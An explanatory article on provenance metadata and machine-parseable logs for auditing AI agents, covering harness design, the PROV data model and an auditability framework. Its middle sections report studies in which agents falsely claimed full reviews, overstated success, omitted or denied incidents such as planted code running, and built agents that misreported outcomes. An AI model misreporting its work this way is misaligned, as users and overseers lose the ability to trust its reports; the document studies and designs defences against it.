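# Provenance metadata and machine-parseable logs for auditing the work of AI agents

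## What an agent leaves behind when it finishes a task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file reader or a command line. Agents now produce code, reports and datasets for people who did not watch the work and may later need to know how an agent made a particular item. Two kinds of record help them. Provenance metadata describes what went into an item, which steps produced it, and who or what carried them out. A machine-parseable log lists the events of a run in a form that a program can query. Without either, a reviewer has only the item and whatever the agent wrote about it.

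### How a run works

A language model only produces text, and a second program, the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action with its arguments, such as a command to run and the folder to run it in. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can take hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

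Writers use the word "agent" loosely. Bolin sometimes applies it to the harness, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. The distinction matters for record-keeping because the harness, which handles every call and result, usually writes the log. In Codex, each tool call and its result carry the same identifier, so a program can match a request to print a README file with the text that came back.

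An agent leaves behind up to three things when it finishes a task: an artefact, a final report and a log. The artefact is anything the agent produced that outlives the run, such as code, a document or a dataset. The final report tells the user what the agent did and found. In Codex, every turn ends with such a message (Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for"), which also signals that control has returned to the user. The core of the log is the transcript, which contains the messages, tool calls and tool results in order.

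A reviewer may not get all three. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that people routinely copy agent outputs into reports, emails and other systems, which strip the run's metadata.

An agent's work can sometimes be checked without reading its log. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", and anyone can verify this by checking whether the reservation exists in the database. Other tasks leave no such record. A code review that skipped a quarter of the files can produce a document that looks exactly like one from a review that covered every file.

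### One run, written down twice

The following example is invented. A user, Dana, asks an agent to review the twelve files of a payments service. The agent opens nine of them, saves its findings in a document called `review.md`, and closes with this final report:

> I reviewed all files and found two defects

Here is the same run as a structured log, meaning one whose entries have named, typed fields. It is in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values.

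```json
{"seq": 1, "time": "10:02:11", "event": "start",
 "agent": "reviewer-1", "for_user": "dana", "task": "review",
 "files": ["api.py", "auth.py", "cards.py", "config.py",
           "currency.py", "fees.py", "ledger.py", "limits.py",
           "models.py", "refunds.py", "retry.py", "webhooks.py"]}

{"seq": 2, "time": "10:02:19", "event": "tool_call", "tool": "read_files",
 "args": {"paths": ["api.py", "auth.py", "cards.py",
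                    "config.py", "currency.py"]},
 "result": {"opened": 5, "failed": 0}}

{"seq": 3, "time": "10:04:40", "event": "tool_call", "tool": "read_files",
 "args": {"paths": ["fees.py", "ledger.py", "limits.py", "models.py"]},
 "result": {"opened": 4, "failed": 0}}

{"seq": 4, "time": "10:07:02", "event": "tool_call", "tool": "write_file",
 "args": {"path": "review.md"},
 "result": {"bytes": 1840, "sha256": "9c41..."}}

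{"seq": 5, "time": "10:07:15", "event": "final_report",
 "text": "I reviewed all files and found two defects",
 "form": {"files_reviewed": 12, "defects_found": 2}}
```

The `sha256` value in entry 4 is a digest, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone edits `review.md` later, its digest will no longer match the value in entry 4.

| Question | Answer from the sentence | Answer from the log |
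|---|---|---|
| How many files did the agent open? | All of them, by implication (false) | Nine of twelve |
| Which files did it miss? | None | `refunds.py`, `retry.py`, `webhooks.py` |
| When did it open `ledger.py`? | No answer | In the call logged at 10:04:40 |
| Is this `review.md` the one the agent saved? | No answer | Yes, if the digest matches |
| How many defects did it find? | Two | Two, but only on the model's word |
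| What are the defects, and do they matter? | No answer | No answer |
| Why did it stop after nine files? | No answer | No answer |

An agent's final message can be wrong without any intent to deceive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares the final responses of twelve models with their transcripts, leaving intent aside, and concludes that the responses are not reliable accounts of what the agents did. Errors can have mechanical causes. For instance, when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, a shorter list of items replaces it in the prompt, so the model may write its closing message from a condensed version of its own work.

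Prose is useful for the last two rows of the table. A fuller final report could explain that `fees.py` rounds an amount twice, that merchants lose a cent on some payments, and that Dana should fix this before the other defect. It could add that the agent skipped `webhooks.py` because the file looked machine-generated. The log above has no field for any of this, and its designer could hardly have foreseen every useful remark. Prose can also describe coverage accurately. Dana could have learned what she needed from the sentence "I opened nine of the twelve files", and some of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested did disclose such gaps.

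Fixed fields have a related weakness when a program checks them. Anthropic's comparison of ways to grade agents describes code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but also as lacking nuance and brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Human and model readers handle free-form text better but cost more. Nian and colleagues concede that their framework has a similar limit, since it covers only rules that a machine can check. Whether an agent disclosed something that could identify a customer depends on what the words mean, so a program cannot determine it from records in their format.

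Large structured records are also hard for people to read. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries, built because large provenance records had become difficult to analyse. But although prose is easier to read, that doesn't help Dana establish which files the agent opened. A false sentence about the files reads as well as a true one, so she needs evidence from outside the sentence to check it.

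### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which a system meets when an auditor can tell whether it broke a policy and, if so, who was responsible. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, keep and make available enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to reach those conclusions. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from the evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

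In the example, the policy is Dana's instruction to review twelve files. Her colleague is auditing if he compares the file list in entry 1 with the paths in entries 2 and 3. The agent's work is auditable because the harness wrote those entries and somebody kept them. If only the closing sentence had survived, he could not have known whether the agent followed the instruction, however diligent he was. For this reason, Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break down into five conditions.

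An organisation can decide to audit an agent's run months later, but it has to set up the necessary recording before the run starts, because an auditor cannot recover a field that the software didn't record.

### A vocabulary for provenance

Computer scientists had a general language for provenance well before language-model agents existed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted a data model called PROV in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of who and what was involved in making, shaping or passing on a thing or a piece of data. The core of the model has three kinds of thing and relations between them. The relations have past-tense names because provenance describes what has already happened.

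| PROV term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects | Each source file; `review.md`; the final report |
| Activity | Something that occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities | The review, from 10:02 to 10:07 |
| Agent | Something that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | `reviewer-1`; Dana |
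| used | The activity began to make use of an entity | The review used `api.py` and eight other files |
| wasGeneratedBy | The activity completed the production of a new entity | `review.md` wasGeneratedBy the review |
| wasAssociatedWith | The agent had a role in the activity | The review wasAssociatedWith `reviewer-1` |

An "agent" in PROV can be a person, an organisation or running software, including an AI agent. Other relations link agents to things and to each other. For example, `review.md` wasAttributedTo `reviewer-1`, and `reviewer-1` actedOnBehalfOf Dana. By the definition of actedOnBehalfOf, Dana keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

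Because an entity is defined by its "fixed aspects", Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as potentially two entities. Likewise, `api.py` as the agent opened it and `api.py` after an edit the next morning are different entities with the same name. The example log holds a digest for `review.md` but none for the source files, so a reviewer who opens `api.py` a week later cannot be sure it is the version the agent read. A well-designed harness would also record a digest for each source file.

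Under PROV's definition of "used", an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If the review never used `webhooks.py`, then nothing in that file shaped the findings. Use followed by generation is necessary but not sufficient for one entity to count as derived from another (`wasDerivedFrom`). Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the agent may have opened `currency.py` and made nothing of it. An auditor can therefore use the log to rule out the three unopened files as sources of `review.md`, but not to establish that the other nine contributed to it.

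In their work on interactive provenance, Souza and colleagues distinguish prospective provenance, the planned structure of a piece of work, from retrospective provenance, the record of its execution. The file list in entry 1 serves as the plan. Without it, the log would still show that the agent opened nine files, but a reader could not tell that it should have opened twelve.

So far the review has counted as one activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents by recording every tool execution and every query to the model as a separate activity, with prompts, responses and data as entities. In these terms, entry 2 is a tool execution that used five files and generated their text. A later query to the model used a prompt containing that text and generated a response containing a call to `write_file`. The execution of that tool wasInformedBy the query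 (PROV's term for one activity using something another generated), and `review.md` wasGeneratedBy the execution. A program can trace this path backwards from the document to `api.py`, but will find no path to `webhooks.py`. PROV-AGENT is designed with longer chains in mind. Its test case is a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which a language model picks control settings layer by layer, and one bad choice can affect later layers.

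### Self-reported and observed fields

Structure alone does not make a log entry trustworthy. In entry 5, the field `files_reviewed` has a name and a numeric type, so a program can read it without interpreting any prose, but its value, 12, is wrong. The model entered that number in a short form that the harness prompts it to fill in along with its closing message.

A field of this kind is self-reported, meaning that the model filled it in to describe its own work. An observed field is filled in by software outside the model, based on what happened. One example is `opened` in entries 2 and 3, where the file-reading tool did the counting. A program that queries the self-reported field returns twelve, while one that adds up the observed fields returns nine. Both results come from the same log and look equally precise, so anyone who queries a log needs to know which software or model supplied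 each value.

The division often falls within a single entry. The harness observed the model sending this text at 10:07:15, which is good evidence that the model made the claim but not that the claim is true. The `args` fields are a mixed case because the model writes them, but as an instruction rather than a description of finished work. If every file in entry 2 had failed to open, the entry would still list the same five paths, next to `"opened": 0`.

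*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of research on agent records, draws much the same distinction for the relations in a provenance record. It calls a relation instrumented when the harness or runtime emitted it and declared when the agent reported it, and it ranks declared relations as the weakest. Its standard example of a declared relation is a model-generated citation, which need not support the sentence it follows. A model's stated reasoning also counts as declared, because it is text the model produced and not an observation of the computation behind its answer. The survey calls a relation inferred when a person or a model judges afterwards that it holds. The claim that a comment in `limits.py` led the agent to the second defect is inferred, because no log entry can show that the agent would have missed the defect without the comment. Testing the claim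 would require replaying the run with the comment removed.

Observed fields also have limits. `"opened": 5` means that a tool opened five files, but the model may have received only the first lines of each. An observed value can also be altered later, so Wang and colleagues treat protection against alteration as a separate attribute of the record. If the log has no entry for `webhooks.py`, the agent may still have opened the file, unless every way of opening it writes to the log. Many harnesses let an agent hand part of a job to subagents, and may store the subagents' activity elsewhere. Smyth and colleagues had to merge those separate session records into the main transcript before they could count the files a run had read.

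## How far agents' reports match what they did

In the invented payments review, the agent claimed to have reviewed all twelve files, but the log showed it had reviewed only nine. Smyth and colleagues measured how often real agents make this kind of mistake. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that includes how the agent scoped its review.

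### Five file reviews, 1,140 runs

Three of the five scenarios use code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two use documents. In one, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the other it turns a backlog of 519 documents into a plan for a software team. All eight proprietary models in the study have context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) large enough for every set of files, so lack of room does not explain why they left files unread. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and registered in advance which lines an agent would have to see to find each one.

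The eight proprietary models ran in their vendors' harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and so contributed 40 runs instead of 100.

A program computes coverage without any model's judgement. For every file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file of the scenario, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and spacing. It then searches the tool results in the transcript for those lines. A file counts as "touched" once one of its unique lines has reached the model or a subagent, whether through a file reader, a search or a bulk command. A filename or a command that mentions the file doesn't count. This is stronger evidence than the `"opened": 5` in Dana's log.

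If an agent touched every file, the program labels the review complete. Otherwise, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) reads the agent's final report and saved brief alongside the coverage results and judges whether the agent disclosed the gap, left it undisclosed, or explicitly claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading in either of the last two cases.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
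|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no better at disclosing unfinished work.

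In the most extreme example that Smyth and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full. Undisclosed gaps can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

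Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% when they had not, so the misses depended largely on what the agents had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to detect. But their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

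Getting agents to read more helps, but it doesn't make them better at disclosing what they skipped. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

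### Reports from real development work

OverclaimBench uses tasks that researchers designed. Two other studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own repositories.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, began with claims that an agent conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 such claims they could classify, 69% overstated success, 13% misreported observations, 12% gave faulty technical explanations and 8% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. Some claims fell into more than one category.

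Overstated success took three forms. In 110 claims, the agent called something complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it said the code would work under a condition that the code did not handle. In another 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test on a mock-up, as proof that the real system would work.

In one of the missing-part cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request that the user wanted updated was tracking a branch in a contributor's separate copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had really carried out each step, and a log listing only successful steps would have supported its claim. To find the error, a reviewer also needed to know where the branch had been pushed.

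Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports, each from a different session, because the cases users had already caught could not be used to estimate how common the problem is. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. The developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

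The 37% figure is not directly comparable with OverclaimBench's 80%, which covers only runs where the agent had left something undone. The 37% figure also counts reports rather than claims, so a report with one false statement among ten true ones counts as unfaithful. The errors also differ in seriousness, since a miscounted to-do list matters less than a fix that never reached the pull request.

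A report can also be accurate and still cover very little of the run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' stated plans, final reports and tool calls across 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a final report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This is partly unavoidable, since a summary has to be shorter than the log, and the median session had 59 actions while the median report made four claims. But when a model was given only the final report and asked to list the types of action taken, its list scored 0.20 against the real log, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code as in those where they didn't, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign that the code will need changes.

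The same study tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it. The researchers reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types, such as read, write and execute. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in order, in each of the others:

```
repair = LCS(R, P) / |R|  -  LCS(R, L) / |R|
```

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps found in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but instead reads, writes and reads, and then reports the three planned steps. Its report matches the plan on all three steps and the log on two of the three, so its score is one third. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

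The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. I treat this result with some caution.

The measure of departure and the repair score both depend on the log. A log with few types of action can therefore match both the plan and the report poorly, which could account for some of the correlation. Controlling for sequence length barely changed the result, but the researchers did not control for the mix of actions.

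### Completion claims and unreported incidents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. They checked the final reports against the transcripts, the delivered code and the feedback the coding agents had received. These records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports from the building tasks and 3 of 19 from the improvement tasks. All nine reports asserted success, and the researchers found no contradictions in reports that admitted partial failure. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

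These rates are much lower than OverclaimBench's, but the check is narrower because it covers only contradicted claims of completion. A report can pass it and still describe work that fails. Eleven of the building runs finished development with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples that the coding agent could see, but averaged 9.9 on cases it had not seen. An agent that accurately reported its high score could still have given its user the wrong impression.

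Agents can also build other agents that misreport outcomes. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended agent, that agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required output categories empty on every unseen case but declared its run complete.

Sometimes an agent's report leaves out an important incident that the user didn't know to ask about. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, placed a Python file in the agent's working folder with the same name as a standard library module. Python can load such a file instead of the real module, an effect called module shadowing. The planted file wrote a harmless marker to disk and then passed control to the real module, so the agent's data-processing task ran normally. A monitor outside the agent's environment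 recorded every change to the relevant files.

The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. Agents expressed some awareness of the security issue in the transcripts of 46 of those 62 trials, but mentioned it in only 13 of the final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

The figure of 46 includes trials where the agent only noted that the file had a side effect or looked suspicious, which it could have written without realising that the code had already run. In 28 trials, the agent explicitly identified the shadowing. Although the user had asked for a data-processing job and not a security review, a user would probably want to know that an untrusted file had run on their machine, and most of these final reports contained no hint of it.

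Inspecting the folder afterwards would not always have shown whether the planted code had run. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end. In another trial, the agent saved its own output under the marker's name even though the planted code had never run.

### How much the objections matter

OverclaimBench's tasks may invite shortcuts. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested folders and spread the evidence for defects across files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% figure therefore describes demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. They also refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its provider.

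An agent can sensibly skip files in a review, for instance when a search for a dangerous pattern answers the question. It should still report accurately what it read, especially as the prompt asked for the review's scope. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, said so, and called a group of 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

OverclaimBench counts a file as touched once an agent has read one line of it, so it counts fewer reviews as incomplete than a stricter rule would. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines, and OverclaimBench still counts that review as complete.

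Using a model to classify claims is a more serious concern. Smyth and colleagues had their judge classify each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or merely failed to disclose the gap, both of which count as misleading. The repeated classifications show that the judge is consistent, but it could still be making the same errors each time.

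Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this kind of weakness in their own study when they compared a model's verdicts with hand coding on whether any logged action supported each of 99 claims. The model accepted 67% of the claims, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Agreement was so poor (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", which an agent wrote after searching the test files without running any tests.

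The judge in OverclaimBench has an easier job because a program has already established which files the agent missed, so the judge only has to interpret what the agent wrote about its coverage. The 80.4% figure depends on the judge, but the 67.9% doesn't. A comparison with human labels would support the 80.4% more strongly than repeated judgements by the same model.

Agents' reports have some value, because many are accurate. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 63% of the work reports they sampled, and 52 of the 61 AgentSWE reports passed the check on completion claims.

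### Intent and reliance

None of these results shows that an agent intended to deceive anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explicitly decline to infer intent from their data. Even in the module-shadowing trials, an agent's earlier remark about a suspicious file does not explain why the agent left the file out of its final report.

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two explanations based on how developers train models. Training may reward reports that look successful, because graders cannot tell whether the agent did the work. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it.

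For someone deciding whether to rely on a report, how often reports are wrong matters more than why. A final report is a useful guide to what the agent produced and which claims need checking. An admission such as "I did not read these files" is especially useful because it identifies a specific gap. A report that admits no gaps is weak evidence that none exist, because agents in OverclaimBench often left gaps undisclosed. Claims that decide whether someone merges, deploys or publishes the work need evidence from outside the report.

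A model can miss unfaithful claims in a report even when it has the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra work reports with the preceding session records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of those that human annotators had identified. Their FaithDetector uses the same model but checks each claim against the records, guided by the error categories from the first part of the study. It caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations and the detector could share mistakes, so some errors may go unnoticed.

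All of these studies needed logs to find the discrepancies. Smyth and colleagues searched tool results for lines from each file, the two SWE-chat studies used session records, and the AgentSWE researchers combined transcripts with delivered code and feedback. The module-shadowing study added a monitor that the agent did not control, which matters if the log itself might be wrong. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of their 395 disputed claims because the surviving records did not establish the state of the work, even though the agents had already conceded that there was a problem.

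## What a record must contain to answer an auditor's questions

To avoid gaps like those that Yang and colleagues found in their records, a developer can start from the questions an auditor will ask and work back to the fields that answer them. Nian and colleagues take this approach. They begin with the verdict that an audit should produce, which has five parts:

```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)
```

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy. r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from undetected changes. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition.

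Suppose Dana's twelve files are in a repository, the shared store of a project's code, and her team requires prior approval for every write to it. The agent saved `review.md` there. An auditor would get the following answers from the example log.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Answer from the example log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | `reviewer-1` saved `review.md` at 10:07:02 |
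| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | After it opened nine files; nothing else appears |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | No answer |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | `reviewer-1`, working for Dana |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | No answer, since nothing protects the entries |

### Actions and their context

A log can omit an action, or it can record the action without the details needed to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues measure these failures separately, with the action coverage rate (ACR) and record fidelity (RF). Both metrics cover only the actions that matter for policy, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers of work, not the model's internal states.

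```
ACR = relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions

RF  = average, over the recorded actions, of
      (needed fields that the record contains / needed fields)
```

Dana's log mentions all three tool calls, so its ACR is 1. Its fidelity (RF) depends on what a reviewer needs. If reconstructing a read takes four fields (the tool, the paths, a digest of each file and the amount of text that reached the model), entries 2 and 3 each have two of them. If reconstructing a write takes the tool, the path and a digest of the saved file, entry 4 has all three. RF is then (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. A log with three entries that each recorded only "a tool ran" would also have an ACR of 1, but its RF would be close to zero.

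Calculating ACR requires a full list of what the agent did. The log cannot provide that list, because any action missing from the log would be missing from the list too. An auditor who has only the log therefore cannot measure ACR, though a developer can do so in a test run with an outside monitor.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers. A phase here is an unbroken stretch of steps of the same kind. Nian and colleagues again use two measures, lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) and gap burden (GB):

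```
LPC = phases that the record shows / phases that occurred
GB  = total length of the phases that the record does not show
```

Suppose the harness blocked the agent's first attempt to save `review.md`, asked Dana for permission, received it and allowed a second attempt. The run then had five phases: reading, the blocked write, the approval, the second write and the closing message. The example log shows three, so LPC is 0.6 and the gap burden is two steps. The gap burden is useful because an LPC of 0.9 could mean that the log lacks one step or a thousand.

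Gaps in a record can change an auditor's conclusion. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and writes an email. A policy check blocks the email, and the agent then changes the text, gets a person's approval and sends the new version. An auditor who sees only the query and the sent email cannot tell whether nothing was blocked or the agent got around the policy by retrying.

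Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish a phase that never happened from one that the software did not record, but they leave this as an open problem.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Policy checkability means that a program can determine from the record whether a run followed a rule. The program may find that the run complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues call the third result undecidable and write it as ⊥. Their structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) is the share of an organisation's rules that can be decided from the record. If Dana's team has four rules and three can be decided from the log, the team's SPDR is 0.75. A second measure, audit detection latency, is the delay between a violation and the moment it becomes detectable from the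 record.

Their Proposition 1 states when a rule becomes undecidable. In plain words, if a rule depends on a field and no relevant entry contains that field, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule, however much else the log contains. In symbols:

```
If there is a field f in F(π) such that
   f ∉ F̂(s; L)  for every step s in S(π),
then π(L) = ⊥
```

Let π be the rule and L the record. F(π) is the set of fields that π requires, and S(π) is the nonempty set of steps that could help decide π. F̂(s; L) is the set of fields about step s that an auditor can recover from L.

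This follows because an auditor can decide the rule only if every field in F(π) appears in at least one of the relevant steps. If f appears in none of them, the auditor lacks a field the rule requires.

To apply the rule about writing to the repository, a program needs the action's type, target and time, and whether and when someone approved it. Entry 4 has the tool, the path and the time, but no entry in the log shows whether anyone approved the write, so the result is ⊥. The result would be the same even if the harness logged every file the agent opened, every word of its messages and every millisecond of delay.

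Now suppose the harness adds an approval field to each write:

```json
{"seq": 4, "time": "10:07:02", "event": "tool_call", "tool": "write_file",
 "args": {"path": "review.md"},
 "approval": {"id": "ap-17", "by": "dana", "time": "10:06:40",
              "for_sha256": "9c41..."},
 "result": {"bytes": 1840, "sha256": "9c41..."}}
```

A program can now compare two times and reach a verdict. The verdict depends on what the field contains:

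| Approval information in the log | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No approval field anywhere | Undecidable | Dana may or may not have approved the write |
| Approval at 10:06:40 | Complied | The approval came before the write |
| Approval at 10:09:30 | Violated | The approval came after the write |
| `"approval": null` | Violated | The harness checked for an approval and found none |

A `null` approval field is evidence of a violation only if the harness includes the field in the record of every write. If the harness adds the field only when an approval exists, a missing field could mean either that nobody approved the write or that nobody logged the approval.

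Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 1 is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the meaning of "required". It is useful in design because a team can list its rules, note the fields each one needs, and check the schema before any agent runs. Its converse is false, though. Suppose the agent made two writes and the log has an approval for only one. The approval field appears among the relevant steps, so the proposition does not apply, but the auditor still cannot decide about the other write.

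Evidence outside the log can sometimes fill a gap in it. For example, if the harness's code refuses every unapproved write, a completed write implies an approval. An auditor who relies on this needs to know which version of the harness was running, so the version must be recorded too.

Even when the record has enough information to check the rule, the verdict can be wrong if the agent fills in the approval field itself, so the harness should write that field when Dana responds.

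Real logs often lack the information needed to check rules about sequences of events. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent runs through a program that checks such rules. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The program's generic rules caught most attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the program could not detect when someone had approved a risky action.

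Even a dated approval may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent can reuse an approval when it retries a task or resumes after a crash, so they would record an identifier for each approval and count its uses. If the agent changed `review.md` after Dana approved it, the `for_sha256` value in the example would no longer match the file's digest.

### Tracing responsibility

The next condition, responsibility attribution, requires the record to connect each action to everyone in the chain behind it, from the component that carried it out to the person who started the work. Nian and colleagues measure attribution completeness (AC) and attribution chain depth (ACD):

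```
AC  = relevant actions with a complete chain / all relevant actions
ACD = average number of participants recovered per action
```

In Dana's run, the chain for each tool call has two participants, `reviewer-1` and Dana. Suppose instead that `reviewer-1` gave the second batch of files to a subagent, `reviewer-2`, and that entry 3 named only the subagent, although the full chain has three participants. AC falls from 1 to 2/3. ACD is (2 + 1 + 2) / 3, or about 1.67, instead of the 2.33 a complete log would give. ACD is hard to interpret alone, because a low value can mean that the log is poor or that the chains were short.

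This condition seems to be the hardest to meet in practice. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools and checks every call before it runs. Aegis stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it identifies only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation behind them.

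A complete chain does not settle who is to blame, either. When several agents contribute to one outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of influences. Shah and Kathrotia separate technical attribution, which locates the step where something went wrong, from legal or organisational responsibility. The log might show that `reviewer-2` skipped three files, but Dana's employer would have to decide whether she should have checked.

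The other four conditions depend on the last, evidence integrity, because an auditor can rely on a detailed log only if later changes to it can be detected. Hash chains and digital signatures can reveal such changes.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when its scores reach thresholds that the organisation sets. They give no guidance on choosing those thresholds, so an organisation could set them low and call almost any log sufficient. They also have not measured all five conditions in a complete audit of one deployed system, and they argue only informally that five conditions are enough. The framework is more useful for finding missing fields than for certifying that a run is auditable.

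### The fields and what each one is for

The fields in this list follow from the five conditions. Few rules need every field, but an auditor who lacks one cannot answer the question beside it.

| Fields | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Run identifier and parent run identifier | Which run does this entry belong to, and what larger job was the run part of? |
| Time and sequence number | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
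| Model, harness and their versions | Which software did the work? |
| User's request, standing instructions and available tools | What did the agent have to do, and what could it do? |
| Tool name, arguments and results | What did the agent try, and what came back? |
| Digests of inputs and outputs | Which version of each file did the agent read or write? |
| Approval identifier, approver, time and scope | Who allowed this action, and exactly what did they allow? |
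| Failures, blocked attempts and retries | Did the agent succeed at once, or did it try something else first? |
| Delegating agent, receiving agent, task and permissions | Who handed over the work, and with what limits? |
| Component that wrote the entry | Is this value self-reported or observed? |

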